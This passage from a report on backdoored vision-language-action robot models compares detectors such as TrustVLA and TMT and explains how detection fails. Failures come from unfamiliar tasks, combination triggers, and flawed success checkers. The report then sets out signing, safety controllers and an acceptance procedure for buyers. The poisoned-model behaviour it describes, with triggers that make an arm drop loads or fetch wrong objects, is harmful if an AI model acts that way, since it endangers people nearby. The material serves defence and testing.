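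Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots, with 30 trials for each of four tasks. On OpenVLA, attacks succeeded in 93% of triggered trials on average without a defence and in 5% with Bera. Bera reduced task success without the trigger by at most one trial in 30. The trigger in these tests was a conspicuous checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap, which looked like a natural part of the scene.

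In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also tested two trigger inversion methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. With these defences, attacks on OpenVLA still succeeded in an average of 75% and 62% of trials, respectively. These rates measure how well the methods neutralised the backdoor, so they don't show how often the methods would have flagged a poisoned model.

Fu and colleagues' defence, TrustVLA, monitors how the model's uncertainty is spread across the image. If the pattern leaves the range seen in clean runs, it hides small regions one at a time until it finds one whose removal restores the normal pattern, then fills that region in. In simulation, TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 runs with BadVLA or INFUSE triggers and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. In tests of two tasks on a real arm, a trigger cut the poisoned model's successes from 17 and 28 out of 30 runs to one on each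 task. TrustVLA raised them to 15 and 24.

These results did not carry over to other backdoors. In October 2026, *TMT* compared its own detector with ten others, including some made for image or language models. STRIP, for example, alters a classifier's input many times and checks whether the predicted class stays suspiciously constant, so the researchers had to adapt it to a model that doesn't predict classes. They fitted each detector on trigger-free runs of three LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other tasks. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of clean runs wrongly flagged.

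| Detector | Originally made for | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Image classifiers | 23% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 1% / 2% |
| TeCo | Image classifiers | 1% / 8% | 6% / 1% | 6% / 2% |
| DUP-MS | Language models | 0% / 0.3% | 5% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| TrustVLA | VLA models | 100% / 1% | 18% / 51% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | VLA models | 100% / 1% | 83% / 9% | 74% / 0% |

TrustVLA was nearly perfect on BadVLA, one of the attacks it was developed on. On GoBA, which makes the arm competently fetch the wrong object, it flagged clean runs more often than triggered ones. STRIP had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of the triggered runs, because its threshold was set on the three familiar tasks and was wrong for the new ones. When calibrated on clean runs from all the tasks, STRIP caught 80% of the GoBA runs but still only 23% of the DropVLA runs, so unfamiliar tasks explain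 only part of the problem.

TMT's own figures also need some caution. One part checks whether the model's internal representation of its inputs looks normal, and another checks how that representation changes between layers. TMT selects the layer for the second check only after the first has flagged a run and the system has confirmed a backdoor incident. Without the second check, TMT detected 15% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. A tester who has never seen the backdoor activate would probably get a result closer to 15%.

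TMT also caught every GoBA run on a real arm without a false alarm. But so did RND, a general anomaly detector that had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs in the main simulation test, so the hardware test may have been easy. TMT may also detect an attack too late. In simulation, it took an average of 5.7 rounds to detect DropVLA after the trigger appeared. If a round lasts 0.4 seconds, that is about 2.3 seconds, and the gripper may already have opened by then.

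The same researchers retrained poisoned models to ignore the trigger, which raised task success in triggered runs from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The training requires matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it can repair a model only after someone has found the trigger.

### Tests before deployment

The published method closest to a pre-deployment test is *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which examines much simpler agents. These agents control simulated humanoid or ant-like bodies in two-player games such as sumo, and a series of moves by the opponent triggers the backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* searches for moves that make the agent perform abnormally badly and classifies it as infected if it finds any. TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds also tested detectors on simple agents, with good results.

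We can't infer much about VLA models from either result. An opponent in a game has a limited set of moves, whereas a robot's camera can capture any object in any position and light. Some methods for language models might still be useful. For example, a tester could search for trigger words in the instruction, or apply a weight detector to the LoRA adapters that developers often use to fine-tune VLA models. But nobody seems to have published the collection of clean and poisoned VLA adapters needed to train such a detector.

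### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Without a dedicated scanner, a tester would probably run the model in a simulator. The warehouse arm might complete 971 of 1,000 simulated tasks, but the test would miss a backdoor triggered by a blue mug if no scene contained one.

The tester learns that the arm's true success rate on these tasks in similar scenes is probably between 96% and 98%. If none of the runs included a dangerous movement, the rate of such movements in similar scenes is probably below 0.3%. The runs also provide evidence about whether the objects present are triggers. If a red carton was in view in 100 runs and the arm completed 97 of them, the carton alone is almost certainly not a trigger that reliably stops the arm.

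A tester who runs the model only without the trigger, such as a mug, learns nothing about what the arm does when it sees the mug. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a model poisoned with BadVLA completed 97.1% of 2,000 simulated tasks without the trigger and none of 2,000 with it. A clean model could easily have the same success rate without the trigger, so that rate is about equally likely for a clean and a poisoned model. A tester who put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the runs should still put it at 1% afterwards.

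More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding objects to the scenes could. If each scene has a one in 1,000 chance of including the mug, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Even then, the tester might see one extra failure among about 29 ordinary ones and assume it was ordinary too.

Testing 200 objects in five runs each would be better. If the mug is one of them and reliably stops the arm, all five of its runs will fail. With an ordinary failure rate of 2.9%, the chance that all five runs with a harmless object fail is about one in 50 million, assuming failures are independent, so the mug would stand out. A backdoor that causes failure in only half of the triggered runs is harder to spot, because it has only a 50% chance of causing three or more failures in five runs.

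This approach works only if a single object is enough to activate the backdoor. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) reports backdoors that require a combination, such as a starting pose, a visual pattern and a word in the instruction. Parts of the trigger mostly did nothing on their own, although in one test a partial trigger worked in 46% of cases. With 200 objects, 100 phrases and 20 starting poses, there are 320 single items to test but 400,000 combinations of all three. Testing each combination five times would take 2 million runs.

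A particular word in the instruction could also keep some of these backdoors inactive while the physical trigger was present. It makes sense to vary the instructions during testing, because a tester who uses the same wording in every run could miss a backdoor even with the trigger object in view. Most of this evidence comes from simulation and from predictions on recorded camera images. The accompanying robot demonstration was scripted and did not use a poisoned model.

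The count of successful runs may itself be wrong. A simulator uses a short program called a success checker to determine whether a task succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) presents a tool that looks for mistakes in these checkers. In one case, a checker reported success although the gripper was still holding the object 21 cm above its stand. A checker that looks only at where the box ends up would also pass a run in which the arm swung through a marked walkway. The tester should therefore record the whole movement and check it against the robot's speed limits and forbidden areas.

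A simulator can repeat a run from the same starting position with and without an added object, which makes it easier to notice a change in the arm's path before a task fails. Some changes will be harmless, since the arm may have to reach around the object. A simulated mug may also look too different from a real one to activate the backdoor, so the most suspicious objects are worth trying on the real robot. Repeating all 1,000 runs on the robot would take about 33 hours at two minutes per run, including resetting the scene.

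## What should accompany a scan before a robot is deployed?

A robot may still have a backdoor even if its model passed every available scan and it behaved well in 1,000 simulated runs. The buyer therefore needs measures that work even if nobody recognises the backdoor. A signature shows who released a model file, and a separate safety controller limits what the arm can do when the model outputs a dangerous command. Most of these measures also protect against ordinary faults, which matters to a small company with a limited budget.

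### What a signature on a model proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. It lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. The buyer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

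One signature can cover the weights, settings, datasets and other files together, so checking it can reveal changes that a signature on the weights alone would miss. If an intruder alters only the warehouse robot's chat template, for example, the template's hash will no longer match the signed list and the check will fail.

The buyer also has to check whose key signed the model. The format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create, so an attacker who uploads a lookalike model can give it a valid signature. It's safer to get the supplier's public key through another channel, such as the purchase contract.

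A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher's model is clean. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid certificate. The article recommends both signing and scanning models. HiddenLayer, the security company that published it, has an interest in both because it helped develop the signing format and sells a model scanner, but the SolarWinds example supports the advice.

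Many models may still have no signature. Pearcy reported in July 2025 that NVIDIA was signing all the models it publishes in its catalogue and that Google was testing the signing format on its model site, Kaggle. Without a signature, a robot maker has to rely on the hash it recorded when it scanned the file.

A provenance record describes a model's origin, including its base model and training data. Suppliers can put this information in a bill of materials for the model, using formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that these formats don't cryptographically verify what they record and that model signing doesn't cover the origin of training data. If a supplier writes that it used only its own recordings, the buyer can't confirm this from the bill of materials or the model's signature.

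Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources and other details to the signed information. The signature would prove that the supplier made these claims, but not that they are true. If researchers later found a backdoor in a public base model, the buyer could still use the record to quickly identify which of its robots use that model.

### Hard limits from a separate safety controller

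A safety controller is a small computer that measures the robot's speed, force and position and stops the motors if any of them passes a fixed limit. It runs a simple program that doesn't depend on why the model gave a command. A poisoned model can still cause harmful movements, but only within those limits.

Speed matters a great deal because the energy of a moving mass, ½*mv*², rises with the square of its speed. If the moving part of the arm and its box together weigh 20 kg, slowing them from 2 metres per second to 0.25 metres per second reduces the energy from 40 joules to about 0.6 joules.

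Limits on area keep the arm away from people, or stop it when someone comes close. The distance at which it has to start stopping is roughly

*d* = *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>b</sub>) + *v*<sub>a</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + ½*v*<sub>a</sub>*t*<sub>b</sub>

Here *v*<sub>p</sub> is the person's speed, *v*<sub>a</sub> is the arm's speed towards the person, *t*<sub>r</sub> is the controller's reaction time and *t*<sub>b</sub> is the braking time. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that brakes in 0.3 seconds needs about 0.8 metres of separation. If the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, the same brakes take 0.9 seconds and the distance grows to about 2.4 metres. A real installation would also need a margin for measurement errors and a person's reach.

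These limits don't cover every kind of harm. A 10 kg box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 147 joules of energy, however slowly the arm was moving when the gripper opened. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, could keep people out of the area under the load, or block the gripper from opening until a sensor detects a shelf beneath the box. Neither measure would stop a poisoned model from putting a parcel on the wrong shelf.

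The controller also has to be independent of the computer that runs the model. If that computer can change the speed limit through an ordinary ROS 2 setting, an intruder or a faulty program can change it too. In the NREC test, a false joint angle disabled a robot's safety system, which shows the danger of a controller relying on data from the part it supervises. A camera that uses AI to detect people could have its own backdoor, so a laser scanner with fixed rules would be a better choice. The controller's firmware needs the same software checks as the rest of the robot.

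### Isolation, staged release, monitoring and rollback

Network isolation restricts the robot's connections to the few it needs, such as the fleet manager and the update server. This would have blocked the status reports that Unitree's G1 sent to outside servers, and it makes services that lack a login harder to exploit. It does not stop attacks that reach the model through the camera, such as a sticker placed on a shelf to mislead it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the buyer also has to leave that connection open.

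In a staged release, the company runs a few robots before switching on the rest. Two robots working eight hours a day for ten days give 160 hours of experience. If a fault occurs at random once per 100 hours on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in that time is 1 − e<sup>−1.6</sup>, or about 80%. For a fault that occurs once per 10,000 hours, the chance is about 1.6%. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until all the robots are running, so a staged release mainly catches accidental faults and triggers that are common on the site.

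Monitoring can catch some of the problems that remain after earlier checks. The robot should record its camera images, instructions, commands and safety stops, and keep these records long enough to investigate an incident. Ten safety stops in front of the same shelf, for example, would be a good reason to look for an unusual object there. Microsoft also recommends monitoring models in production, along with a secure build process and rigorous testing before release.

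The company needs an earlier version it can return to if something goes wrong. It should test the rollback before the robots start work, because a rollback that fails during an incident may leave the whole fleet out of use. It helps if the company can roll back the model separately, since an older version of the complete software may contain flaws that the supplier has since fixed. If a backdoor came from the base model, earlier versions probably have it too. The robot then needs a way to finish or stop its work without the model, such as manual control.

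### An acceptance procedure for a bought robot

Suppose a company is buying 20 warehouse robots. The supplier fine-tuned a public vision-language-action model with a LoRA adapter, merged the adapter into the model and compressed the result to fit the robot's computer. Before delivery, the company asks for:

- the SBOM, the firmware images, and a reason for every program that starts with the robot and every outside address it contacts
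- the name and version of the base model, plus signed copies of the adapter, the merged model and the compressed model
- a record of who collected the fine-tuning data and who could change it
- the results of the supplier's own security tests, including tests of its cloud servers
- the safety controller's limits and the names of the people who can change them

These requests belong in the contract. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require makers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), but lets them decide whether to give users a copy. It also lets buyers set stricter conditions.

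If a supplier refuses to hand over the weights, an independent laboratory that both sides trust could examine them under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses that too, the company deploying the robots can't scan the weights, and it would be sensible to use the robots only where people can't come within their reach.

The company runs the cheap checks first, and it scans every model file before anyone loads it.

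| Order | Check | Version checked | Result that stops acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signatures and hashes | Every delivered file | A mismatch the supplier can't explain |
| 2 | File scan on an isolated machine | Every model file | Code the model doesn't need |
| 3 | SBOM lookup, static analysis, ROS 2 permissions, network discovery | Software as installed on the robot | A flaw that lets an outsider move the robot |
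| 4 | Comparison with the public base model | Merged model before compression | A change the adapter doesn't account for |
| 5 | Trigger-word search and simulated runs with added objects | Merged and compressed models | A repeatable dangerous movement |
| 6 | Physical test of the safety controller | The robot itself | A movement beyond any limit |

Suppose the first check finds no mismatch. The second finds a pickle file with old training settings that the robot doesn't need, so the supplier removes it and signs the files again. In the third check, the SBOM lookup and static analyser produce 60 alerts, most of them irrelevant, but the review of ROS 2 permissions shows that any program on the robot can send commands to the arm. The supplier must fix this before the procedure continues.

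The fourth check uses simple arithmetic. If the supplier only merged its adapter into the public model, then

θ<sub>merged</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub> − *sBA* ≈ 0

where *BA* is the adapter's update and *s* is the scaling factor from its settings file. Anything much larger than a rounding error means that somebody made another change. A result near zero rules out other edits to the merged model, but it doesn't show that the base model or the adapter is clean. The company could run a weight detector on the adapter as well. Since no published detector has a record on this kind of adapter, an alarm would be a reason to question the supplier, and a low score would mean little.

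If the company has several suitable detectors, it makes sense to choose ones from different developers. Reese and colleagues found that a combination of detectors from several TrojAI teams did better than combinations of one team's detectors.

In the fifth check, the testers try 200 objects in five simulated runs each. When a shiny flask is in view, the arm fails all five runs with either version of the model. The testers can't tell whether this is a planted backdoor or a shortcut the model learned by accident, but they can decide what to do based on the consequences. If the arm just stops, the company might accept the robots and keep such flasks out of the area until the supplier has retrained the model. If the arm swings towards the walkway, the company should reject the model whether or not the flaw was planted. Retraining may not remove a backdoor, so a retrained model has to go through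 all the checks again.

In the sixth check, the testers bypass the model and send bad commands directly to the arm, such as to move at twice the permitted speed or into the walkway. This is the most important check because the first five can't rule out a backdoor, and the limits protect people if there is one. Good results in the other five should never be a reason to loosen a limit.

Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, for example that an unknown object could make an arm drop a box. This should be the person responsible for the safety of people on the site, not the supplier or a purchasing manager with a delivery date to meet. The decision should be in writing and state its conditions and a review date. Nobody should be able to waive a failed safety controller test or an open flaw that gives outsiders control of the arm.

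After acceptance, the checks to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or compression | All checks on the model, then a staged release |
| New chat template or model settings | Signatures, file scan and simulated runs |
| Software patch, with the model's hash unchanged | Software checks, plus some simulated runs if the patch affects the program that runs the model |
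| New safety controller firmware or limits | Software checks on the firmware and the physical test |
| New gripper, heavier boxes or another site | Risk assessment and the physical test |
| Newly published attack or better scanner | A scan of the stored files, even if the robot is unchanged |

### What laws, standards and guidance ask for

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must test security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from new functions, so a buyer could install a patch without accepting a new model. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

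The act also covers cloud functions that the maker provides and the product needs, so it would probably apply to a flaw like the missing ownership check on Unitree's servers.

The act's essential requirements don't include testing model weights. The closest requirement is to protect programs, commands and settings against unauthorised changes, and checking the model's signature at start-up could help meet it. The act's preamble says that risk assessments for high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

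Since 11 September 2026, the act has required a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability to send an early warning within 24 hours (TechInformed, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty covers older products, including those the maker no longer supports. It doesn't require makers to search their old products for flaws, so a maker that never looks may have little to report. The act's other duties apply to products already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on such modifications in July 2026.

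From 20 January 2027, robots must also meet the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The certification company Nemko explains that connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and that makers must secure control systems and software against tampering. A technical standard for this requirement, prEN 50742, was still in development when Nemko wrote.

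The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says the effect will depend on the requirements' precise content. It describes AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. If a separate controller handles safety, the model that moves a robot's arm may not count as high-risk, so the new rules might never require a test of its weights.

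ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, changed in 2025. The US standards body ANSI says the changes include cybersecurity requirements, as far as they affect safety, and clearer functional safety requirements. The standard now sorts robots into two classes based on their mass, force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. These physical limits are relevant whatever software the robot runs. The Robot Report says Part 2, which is for companies that install robots, stresses risk assessment.

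Guidance from US and UK agencies is mostly voluntary. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to inspect outside models in a secure environment before using them. The ETSI standard is based on the UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI security.

| Text | Vulnerability handling | Scanning or security testing | Test of model weights |
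|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Required | Regular tests, with no set method | Not among the essential requirements |
| Machinery Regulation | Protection against tampering | No particular scan | None so far; AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Cybersecurity where it affects safety | None among the main changes described | None among the main changes described |
| ETSI standard | Part of a wider set of security duties | Security tests before release and before use | Model evaluations, but no particular weight scan |
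| US and UK joint guidance (2024) | Advised | Inspection of outside models advised | No binding requirement |

TrojAI's final report goes further than these texts, though its recommendations are not binding. Reese and colleagues want organisations to have a dedicated "AI red team", which attacks models to find their weaknesses, or a certification body that tests models before they go into critical systems. Because no single safeguard is enough, they also recommend careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs or outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring.

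### Can a small maker afford all this?

A small robot maker could object that this is a lot of work to guard against an attack that hardly anyone has seen outside a laboratory. The evidence partly supports this objection. TrojAI's researchers knew of no real attackers using hidden triggers, and no examination of a commercial robot has reported a poisoned model. Reese and colleagues argue that growing investment in AI gives criminals more reason to plant backdoors, which is plausible but still a prediction.

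The cost per robot is also higher for small companies. If the acceptance procedure takes an engineer three weeks at €2,500 a week, it costs €375 per robot for a company buying 20 and €7,500 for a company buying one. The three weeks are a guess, but Kim and Kim needed about two weeks per robot system just to write the rules for fuzzing.

Small makers may also be poorly prepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the previous year. Greenbone sells security products, and the survey measured awareness, not cost. The act exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can still be fined for breaking its other rules.

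Most of the procedure deals with well-documented threats. Researchers have taken over robots from several makers, and attackers have used public model files and chat templates to spread malware. A safety controller is worth having even if nobody attacks the robot, because a clean model can also make dangerous mistakes.

The objection is therefore strongest against the checks that look only for poisoned weights. A small maker could reasonably limit these to comparing the model with its base model and running a modest number of simulations with added objects, then spend the rest of its budget on software checks and the safety controller. For a robot that works near people, cutting the physical test to save money would be a mistake.

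Companies could also share the cost of scanning. Many robot makers build on the same few public models, so a certification body could examine each base model once and publish a signed result with the file's hash. A small maker would then only have to confirm that its copy matches the hash and check its own adapter. The published result would be no more reliable than the detectors used to produce it, and every maker that relied on it would miss the same vulnerabilities.
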